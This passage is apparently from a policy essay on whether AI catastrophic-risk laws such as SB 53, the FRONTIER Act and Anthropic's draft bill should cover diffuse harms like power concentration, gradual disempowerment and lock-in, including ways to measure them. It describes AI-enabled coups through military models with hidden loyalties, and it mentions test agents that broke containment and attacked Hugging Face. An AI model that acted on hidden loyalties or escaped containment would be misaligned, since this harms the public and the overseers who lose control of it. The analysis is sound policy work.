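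Hadshar describes three ways AI could enable a military coup. An army might train its AI systems to obey a head of state instead of the law, plotters might have given the systems a hidden loyalty, or a group with much better hacking tools might take the systems over. A small group can also gain power without a coup, through wealth and control of information. In her invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government gathers the country's AI development under one council, on which Apex holds three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, but drops the idea after the council's AI-generated forecasts show economic collapse. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to. The US economy has tripled by then, and the story contains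 no attack or casualties.

Hadshar gives several good reasons to doubt such scenarios. Powerful people will fight to keep their positions. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Competition between developers might give many groups equally good AI, and almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, has an interest in preventing one group from taking over. Seizing a single government would not give a group complete control, because no government makes all the important decisions in the world.

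She replies that existing checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour. The record of mature democracies is less reassuring if plotters no longer need many helpers. People's shared interest in stopping the plotters also protects them only if they understand in time what is happening, and in her scenario most people get their news and advice from AI systems that the two companies built. She considers this outcome a serious possibility but does not forecast it, and she reports that experts disagree about which of the mechanisms matters most.

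### How an arrangement could become permanent

Regimes end when leaders die, successors change course, officials defect, citizens revolt or enemies defeat them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (listed by the research organisation Forethought under October 2022) that advanced AI could weaken most of these causes. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human mental work, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years.

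A written constitution depends on judges and officials whose understanding of it changes over generations. People can copy software exactly, compare the copies, and repair any that differ. If such software also ran the army and the police, the regime would not have to worry about defections. The regime would still need to be safe from outside rivals, so the most extreme kind of lock-in requires one institution, or a stable alliance, to dominate the world.

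Lock-in could make either of the other two harms permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore human influence, which could happen while people survive and prosper.

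Even some supporters of the idea of lock-in have criticized the case for it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in its author's series of essays on AI and the long-term future. It describes the series' earlier discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, partly fills that gap. But showing that a technology would permit lock-in doesn't show that anyone will gain the dominance to impose it. The weaker claim that an oppressive regime could last 200 years is easier to defend, and such a regime would be a grave harm even if it then fell.

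A casualty count does not measure how long a harm lasts or whether it is reversible. An attack that injures 60 people crosses the American threshold even if they all recover within a year, while an irreversible but bloodless change of regime adds nothing to the count.

### Changing one clause at a time

The three state definitions are nearly identical, so one test covers them all. A harm must be of a specified kind, meet the threshold, come from a single incident, occur by a listed route and not fall under an exclusion. Removing one condition would therefore add only harms that meet all the others.

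Consider four cases:

- **Gradual disempowerment:** over 20 years, companies and public agencies replace most of their staff with AI, and elections come to matter less. Nobody dies as a result.
- **Bloodless power concentration:** a few executives come to control government decisions, as in Hadshar's scenario.
- **Violent coup:** a general directs AI-powered drones to seize the capital, and 300 people die in one night.
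- **Lock-in:** a ruling group automates its police, its army and the choice of its successors, and no opposition can remove it.

| Change to the definition | Gradual disempowerment | Bloodless power concentration | Violent coup | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Lower the threshold to one death | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Drop the single-incident rule | Out | Out | Out | Out |
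| Drop the listed routes | Out | Out | In, unless it is lawful federal activity | Out |
| Drop the federal exclusion | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Add loss of political control as a harm | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Add loss of political control, and drop both the single-incident rule and the listed routes | In, if one developer's model contributes materially | In, unless it is lawful federal activity | In, unless it is lawful federal activity | In, unless it is lawful federal activity |

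Lowering the threshold to one death would extend the definitions to, for example, a single murder by an unsupervised model, but it would make no difference to any of the four cases. The coup already kills six times as many people as the threshold requires, and the other three cases kill nobody. If absolute disempowerment drove a million people to die of poverty, the toll would be 20,000 times the threshold, but the deaths would still not result from a single incident or occur through one of the listed routes. The threshold excludes many small attacks, but few diffuse harms that the other clauses don't already exclude. California and New York brought their laws no closer to covering these harms when they halved it.

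The dollar half of the threshold barely covers these harms either. Property includes intangible property, but on an ordinary reading a lost job or a weaker vote is not property of any kind. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the enacted law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, contains no exception for falls in share prices, although the legislative committee's September analysis described one. Even if such losses counted, they would have to come from a single incident, by one of the routes the law lists.

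If the definitions counted loss of political control as a harm, they would cover a sudden takeover by a model acting alone, even if nobody died. They would still not cover a gradual loss of control, because the harm would have to arise from one incident.

Dropping the federal exclusion would affect cyberattacks more than killings. One listed route covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a person had done it, and a killing that is lawful for a federal agent isn't murder. The same route covers an unsupervised cyberattack whether or not it would be a crime. If a federal agency lawfully let a model destroy $2 billion of communications equipment in an emergency, only the exclusion would keep the damage from counting.

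The definitions would cover gradual disempowerment only with all three changes in the last row, and even then a developer could contest the result. When dozens of companies' models replace workers across an economy, each company can argue that its own models did not "materially contribute". Many of the models may also be too small to qualify as frontier models.

These results only partly support the critics, who are right that the laws recognise no harm except deaths, injuries and lost property, and that this excludes a loss of influence. But the listed routes would exclude it even if influence could be measured perfectly. The routes reflect the dangers California's legislators had in mind. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

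### Ten thousand small losses

The single-incident rule excludes some countable harms too. Suppose criminals who don't know one another use AI models to steal $1 million each from 10,000 companies:

10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion

Each theft takes $1 million, far below the $1 billion threshold, so none of the $10 billion in losses counts. If one unsupervised model instead stole $1.1 billion from a single bank, the whole amount would count, although the loss would be about a ninth as large. The threshold applies to each incident separately, so even a million of the smaller thefts, totaling $1 trillion, would not qualify.

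The definition leaves out these losses because the thefts have no common cause, not because the losses are hard to measure. Police and insurers could add them up. If a single unsupervised model had carried out all 10,000 thefts in one operation, a prosecutor might argue that they were one incident. The wider wording of SB 53's July 2025 draft would have made that argument easier, but it would not have treated thefts by thousands of unconnected people as one incident.

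Even without the single-incident rule, the definition would exclude thefts in which a criminal guided the model throughout, because they don't follow any of the routes it lists.

### A coup that kills hundreds

A violent coup is the most likely of these cases to meet the casualty count, but whether it falls within the definitions depends on how the plotters control their weapons. In the case in the table, the general's drones are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They act under his supervision and remain under their user's control. The 300 deaths were therefore not caused in any of the listed ways.

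The result is less clear if the general gives a single order and leaves the drones to choose whom to attack. A court might find that the drones acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and that their conduct would have been murder if people had done it. A coup is more likely to qualify this way if the plotter replaces more of the soldiers with AI.

A coup would fall within the definition more directly if it relied on AI with hidden loyalties. If the army's drones secretly served the head of the company that made them, they would have evaded the control of their user, which is one of the routes the definition lists. If plotters hacked the drones, the state laws would cover the hack only if a model had carried it out without supervision. The FRONTIER Act might also cover a hack that people directed.

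The federal exclusion applies only to lawful activity, and coups are normally unlawful. But a president who used the armed forces to stay in office might claim emergency powers, and if the attempt succeeded, the judges who ruled on that claim might owe their positions to the president. A developer writing its frontier AI framework would have to decide for itself, years earlier, whether such a use of its model was foreseeable and whether it would be lawful.

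Even a coup that met every condition would count only because of the deaths, injuries or property damage it caused. The same takeover with 40 casualties and little damage would not count.

The laws' reporting duties don't fill this gap. SB 53's category for deceptive models covers models that deceive their developer, not its customers. If a company's leaders secretly trained a model to deceive the army that bought it, the company would not have to report the deception under that category.

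## The case for a definition that can be counted

People who defend the thresholds can accept that these leave out gradual disempowerment, bloodless power concentration and lock-in. They argue that a legal definition must also be clear enough for a company to know what the law requires and for a judge to tell when an official has exceeded their authority, and that enough legislators must be willing to vote for it. Other laws can then cover the dangers this one omits.

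### Fair notice to companies

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains when it is worth fixing a law's content in advance. A rule costs more to write, because the legislature has to work out its content before anyone acts. A standard costs more to use, because each company has to guess how a court will read it, and the court then has to settle its meaning after the event. In simplified form, the rule is cheaper overall when:

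n × s > W

W is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving each time somebody applies it, and n is the number of times it is applied. Suppose that defining "catastrophe" precisely costs a legislature an extra $2 million in research and hearings, and saves developers $100,000 in legal and expert advice for each model they release. The rule would then pay for itself after 20 releases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as a law intends if they can find out cheaply, beforehand, what it requires.

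The size of the penalties strengthens this argument. Under the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that fails to publish its framework or report an incident could owe up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost $30 million. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If the incident were "a serious concentration of power", two honest companies could disagree by years about when the 72 hours began. There would be much less room for disagreement if a company learned of a 51st casualty from a single cyberattack by its unsupervised model.

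Critics can answer that this supports rules in general and not this particular rule. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how simple or complex it is. A legislature could write a longer but equally definite rule that also defined some diffuse harms in advance, for example by requiring a report whenever one company's models draft more than half of an agency's decisions. The saving from using a rule may also be modest, because Kaplow's reasoning favours rules for conduct that happens often, and only a few companies train frontier models.

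The number also settles only one part of the definition. A count of 50 casualties is easy to check after an attack, but before a release it has to be forecast. The words "foreseeable and material" are still a standard that requires judgement, and a developer may lack the tools to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act would leave part of this problem to verification organisations, which would propose their own benchmarks and metrics when applying for a licence.

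### Limits on the power to halt a model

A definition based on countable harms can also limit officials' discretion, which matters most when a law lets them shut a product down. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce do this in two steps.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for that. The developer would then have 10 days to request an expedited hearing within the department. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and rule within 30 days of the request.

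To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding that gave the facts and the main reasons. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so together they could keep a model out of use for 135 days before the first renewal. Every order would have to state what would end it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

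A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, a judge checks whether the Secretary's evidence and reasons support the order, rather than estimating the danger afresh. The threshold gives the judge something definite to look for, which is a way this model could cause that much harm in one incident. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, a defence of the bill from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for having the department "intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

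Suppose that section 8 also covered any model that "dangerously concentrates power". Every leading AI company has a good deal of power, so a Secretary could halt the model of a company that had criticised the president and spare one whose owner had paid for the president's campaign. Both decisions would fit the wording, and a judge would have few criteria for reviewing them. The clause would then have helped a president concentrate power, which it was meant to prevent.

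Recent events give this worry some support. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, CNA reports. The administration's export controls then kept two of the company's models out of service from June 12 to July 1, according to The News International. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called this an awkward use of an export law to hold back the Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner (*Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*, 2026). Section 8 would forbid such improvised restrictions, even by the president, when they were based on imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any restriction that was based wholly or substantially on that risk and did not follow the section's procedure.

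These protections have gaps. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June suspension lasted 19 days, so the government could have imposed one just as long under section 8 and lifted it before any judge examined the facts. The ban on other methods also applies only when catastrophic risk is the reason for acting. An official who cited foreign access to a model, or some diffuse harm, could argue that section 8 did not apply. A narrow definition therefore limits the Secretary's power but also leaves other federal officials less restrained.

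Critics can also propose separating the definition from the power to suspend, so that a law could require companies to report on power concentration but allow suspensions only for countable harms. Another option, suggested in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is to let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluator who had too little access to do the job. A judge could verify either without estimating how many people might die. The list also includes a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", for which Anthropic recommends California's definition.

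### A company drafts the limit on itself

Anthropic's draft bill grew out of that framework and proposes conditions under which the government could halt the company's own products. Developers could pay their outside evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков* (2026), which draws on Politico's report, links the draft's ban on shutdowns by other agencies to the June suspension.

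Some critics object that the threshold excludes too much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not justify a suspension. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes the same point about a model that might kill only a few people. It also criticizes the draft for omitting AI-powered fraud and concentrating regulatory power in a single agency.

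Others object more to the conditions attached to the threshold than to the number. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from people who had read the draft. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the agency head would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not have to defer to this judgement. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to stop a dangerous model. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same objection.

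Charlie Bullock called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and he defended its caution. He wrote that someone who takes the dangers seriously might still weaken the emergency power if they didn't trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse that power. The journalist Kelsey Piper was less sympathetic. She concluded that Anthropic admits its work is extremely dangerous but is terrified of a government that could make it stop at short notice.

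Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, that the threshold would not relieve companies of liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. That last claim is hard to reconcile with press reports that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model.

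Mowshowitz replied that safety advocates had always wanted lower thresholds and industry higher ones, and that events had since strengthened the advocates' case. He cited the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that the attack "would not trigger anything" without $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. This is an overstatement, because according to Cimino the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The power to suspend depends on what a model might do next, so Commerce could use a smaller attack as evidence that a much larger one was imminent.

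Mowshowitz would also let the government halt a model first and defend the order in court afterwards, because nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. Section 8 follows that sequence, while Anthropic's draft has the government go to court first. Neither procedure has been applied to a harm above the threshold. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, published by the law firm Baker Botts on November 5, 2026, notes that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

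### A text that can pass

Narrow definitions may attract support that broad ones would lose. In a TechCrunch interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Zeff (2025) asked Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, why the bill concentrated on deaths, cyberattacks and bioweapons. Wiener answered that AI also brings discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams, and that other bills had addressed those. He said SB 53 was "never intended to cover the field" and dealt with "one specific category of risk". The idea had come to him from startup founders and engineers in San Francisco.

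SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047 had. Anthropic, which never formally supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and a Meta spokesperson called the newer bill a step in the right direction.

The narrow category has also brought members of both parties together in Congress. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support such a bill. They began with a 269-page discussion draft. Seven weeks later they introduced its core provisions, on frontier oversight, as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

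Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

This is decent evidence that politicians can agree on catastrophic risk as a subject, but weaker evidence that they need a countable definition to do so. Zeff attributes SB 53's popularity partly to its being milder than SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus across state bills, but that consensus is about publishing safety frameworks. The spread of the same two numbers doesn't prove that each set of drafters weighed them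 and agreed, since Anthropic says it simply took them from California.

The numerical threshold did not satisfy industry groups either. Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reports that Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained that SB 53 was "untethered to measurable standards" and that its reporting duties were vague. The bill already contained the threshold when he said this. Defenders of the threshold can argue that a group that finds this bill too vague would fight a clause on lock-in much harder. Critics can answer that industry would call almost any new duty vague, so legislators gain little by leaving such clauses out to please it.

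The federal bargain also remains fragile because a shared definition doesn't settle who gets to regulate. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter" when the discussion draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many Democrats oppose it too.

### Leaving other harms to other laws

Wiener's answer implies that SB 53 covers catastrophes and other statutes cover other harms. This works only if the law on catastrophes doesn't block the other statutes. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a uniform national standard, and section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in certain areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

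Section 9 covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. It preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws that protect minors, and a state's control over its own use of AI. The table applies the wording to six possible state laws.

| Possible state law | Would section 9 block it? |
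|---|---|
| Developers must publish their tests for biological weapons risk | Yes |
| Developers must tell the state whenever a safety feature fails badly, even if nobody is hurt | Probably yes |
| Developers must publish a yearly study of how far customers depend on their models | Probably not |
| Banks must check AI lending decisions for discrimination | No |
| Chatbots must verify users' ages | No |
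| State agencies must keep human staff able to do the work they give to AI | No |

Defenders of the narrow definition can draw a good argument from the third row. Growing dependence on AI is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, so states could still make developers disclose what they know about it. If Congress added gradual disempowerment to the federal definition and left section 9, the clause on state law, unchanged, states would lose that power. The narrow definition therefore protects state laws on diffuse harms, and critics who want to widen it would also have to change section 9 to preserve those laws.

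The bill ties the other two areas to catastrophic risks, but its clause on incident reporting refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the examples include any material failure of a safety measure. The clause also blocks state duties to report other events that bear on "catastrophic harm", a term the bill leaves undefined. It protects any company that builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duty to report incidents applies only to frontier developers. A smaller company could therefore escape both state and federal reporting duties. Incident reports are one way a state might first learn of a diffuse harm.

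Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. On Calvin's reading, it would also stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Cimino says that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and that Anthropic will revise the text to preserve more of the states' role. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, objects that the draft is weaker than some state laws, including in the types of risk it covers. A federal law that covered fewer dangers than the state laws it replaced could leave some dangers unregulated.

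Critics' more basic reply is that a state allowed to pass a law won't necessarily pass it. The harms on Wiener's list have victims who can ask legislators for help, such as a worker who lost a job or a customer who fell for a scam. Gradual disempowerment may have no such victims until it is far advanced. States also have little power over the federal government. If a president used AI to take control of the army or the civil service, a state could not regulate how federal agencies used the model, and the catastrophe laws exclude any lawful part of that use.

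## Proposals to measure the diffuse harms

The case for defining catastrophic risk by countable harms is weaker if researchers can also count diffuse harms. Some think they can, and that these harms are unmeasured mainly because few people have tried to measure them. They have made most of their progress with chatbot conversations, where data are plentiful, and less with political power. None of them designed their measure as a legal threshold.

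### Conversations that mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

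A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these distortions. For example, if a user suspects that their neighbours are spying on them and Claude says this is certain, the conversation has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

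Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

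The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude. The study also assesses each conversation separately, so someone who hands over one more decision every week for a year might appear in the data only as a series of mild cases. And a government could automate its whole civil service without changing any of these rates. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

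### Scoring the models

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave, not how their behaviour affects users. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 queries for each of six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies of 25 models out of 10, deducting points for each fault on a list. In one test, a statistics student asks for guidance on a problem but does not want to be told the answer. A model that asked guiding questions scored 10, and one that explained the answer scored 0.

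Average scores ranged from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for respecting the user's values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on respecting values, where the test users had odd priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money. The Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% for keeping their distance when users proposed a close personal or professional relationship, but the newer Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

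Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The o3 model agreed better with the average human rating, at 0.58. If people disagree this much about which replies support a user's agency, a company could reasonably dispute a low score. The benchmark also covers only single replies to invented queries in English, so it can't show whether a real user lost any control over their life.

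### Looking for lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study the lock-in of beliefs, not of regimes. They suggest that a language model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them, and that the users mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The model then learns from these more confident users, and the cycle continues. In their mathematical version, one AI model and its users are trying to estimate some quantity. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer when:

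(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI model gives each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the model's. With 100 users and weights of 0.2, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 4 and the error becomes permanent. With weights of 0.05, it is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

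They then simulated the process with a small OpenAI model, which played 100 people with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. The model also played an expert whom all 100 consulted and whose views came from theirs. Another model placed each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On every topic, the group ended up close to 0.1 or 0.9. Because the same model played everyone, this may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

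For evidence about real people, the team used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of categories, and concentrated on those related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity amounts to:

D = 1 − log R ÷ log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree. To find R, the researchers pick two concepts at random from the messages, find the smallest category containing both, and divide T by the size of that category. R is the average of this ratio over many pairs. If the tree has 10,000 concepts and the smallest category containing each pair has 100, R is 100 and D is 0.5. D is 0 if every message mentions the same concept.

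Over the year, this measure fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three of the website's model updates that had enough data to check. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a loss after these updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

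People may also have started asking ChatGPT about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. Even if their beliefs did narrow, that is lock-in only if they can't broaden them again, and the data don't measure whether they can.

### Measuring power

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define the outcome they fear in three parts: AI allows one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The only numerical threshold is the word "majority". The definition is meant to help researchers and officials decide which scenarios to work on first, but each part could have its own indicator.

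Political scientists already publish an indicator for much of the second part. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg collects ratings of countries from over 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, covers the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, the rule of law, and the ability of courts and legislatures to restrain a government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average country's score has fallen 10% from a peak of 0.41 in 2012. In the United States, the measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025.

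V-Dem is probably the best evidence that diffuse harms are measurable. Every year it scores how restrained presidents are, which is about as abstract as anything critics want laws to cover, and it publishes margins of error for its index. But the index rates countries' political institutions and doesn't estimate how much of a decline AI caused. If executives of an AI company gained control of government decisions while elections, courts and newspapers carried on as before, the score might hardly change.

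Economic power is easier to count. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Suppose four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the computing power used for frontier AI:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The 2023 US merger guidelines lowered the level at which a market counts as "highly concentrated" from 2,500 to 1,800, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The four companies' market is far above both levels. Exceeding the level isn't an offence, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the authorities presume a merger is illegal if it takes the index above 1,800 and raises it by a set amount, now about 100 points. A merger of the two smallest companies in the example would raise it by 400. A company that reached a 40% market share by building its own data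 centres would not trigger the presumption.

The result also depends on whom and what one counts:

| What is counted | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate companies | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| The same companies, but one government directs the two largest | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 |
| The same companies, after the two largest each split in half | 20, 20, 15, 15, 20, 10 | 1,750 |
| All computing power, if frontier AI uses a quarter of it and thousands of small firms share the rest | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and many tiny shares | About 190 |

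The index measures market structure, meaning how few companies could raise prices or refuse to serve a customer, but not political control. The four companies score 3,000 whether they obey the courts or have bribed the judges. If a president can give orders to the two largest, 5,400 is more realistic, but only someone who already knows about the orders would count those two as one company.

Real figures have the same limitation. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, which alone gives an index of at least 6,889. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. If the three had equal shares of exactly two-thirds and everyone else's share were tiny, the index would be about 1,480, below the official threshold. Few people would conclude from the higher index that Nvidia is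 more likely than the other three to take over a government.

### Counting well-being instead of deaths

Another approach is to keep a catastrophic threshold but count something other than deaths. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them sceptical of AI's dangers and half concerned about them. It asked them about several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10, as measured by people's ratings of their own lives.

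The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups had been much further apart on extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, at 0.12% and 20%. The question with closer agreement covered both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, so the forecasts don't show how much each contributed.

A well-being threshold would cover mass poverty and misery that no single incident caused. It would miss a population that was comfortable but powerless, which is what Kulveit and colleagues expect from relative disempowerment. The institute came closer to measuring that harm by asking when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". But not everyone would consider such displacement bad, and it's unclear whether people who freely follow good advice from AI have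 been displaced.

### Choosing a baseline

A harm is a change for the worse, so measuring it requires a starting point. V-Dem's report shows how much the choice matters. Democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but weighting by population puts it back to its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. Both declines began years before ChatGPT's release. V-Dem also recalculates all its past scores every year, so a law that referred to "a 10% fall since 2012" might apply one year and not the next, even if nothing had changed in the country.

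It's hard to say whether Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% is high, because nobody knows how often friends, horoscopes or search engines confirm a person's delusions.

The best reply is that a law can choose a baseline by convention, as it chose the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It could name a year and an edition of the data, and measure only changes from then on. Tests of weapons uplift also need a baseline, since evaluators have to compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. A fixed baseline would work for later changes, but it would treat any influence people had already lost by the chosen year as normal.

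### Attributing a trend to one developer

Even a company with full access to its own data may be unable to explain a trend. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, particularly from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not attribute it to any single cause. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. Attributing a national decline in democracy to one of several AI companies would be much harder.

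Qiu and colleagues suggest experiments. A company could give an update to a random half of its users and compare the two groups. If the severe rate is normally 0.076% and the update raises it by a fifth, each group would need roughly 570,000 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, and more if the same people appeared repeatedly. A large developer could collect that many in a day.

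Such an experiment can measure a model's short-term effects on its users, but not what happens when every employer in a country adopts AI, because there is no matching country to serve as a control group. Supporters of measurement can answer that regulators would need to establish blame for those harms to penalize a developer, but not to require a report from it. A law could require every large developer to disclose how many public agencies use its models and for what, and researchers could then study the combined effect.

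### Gaming the measure

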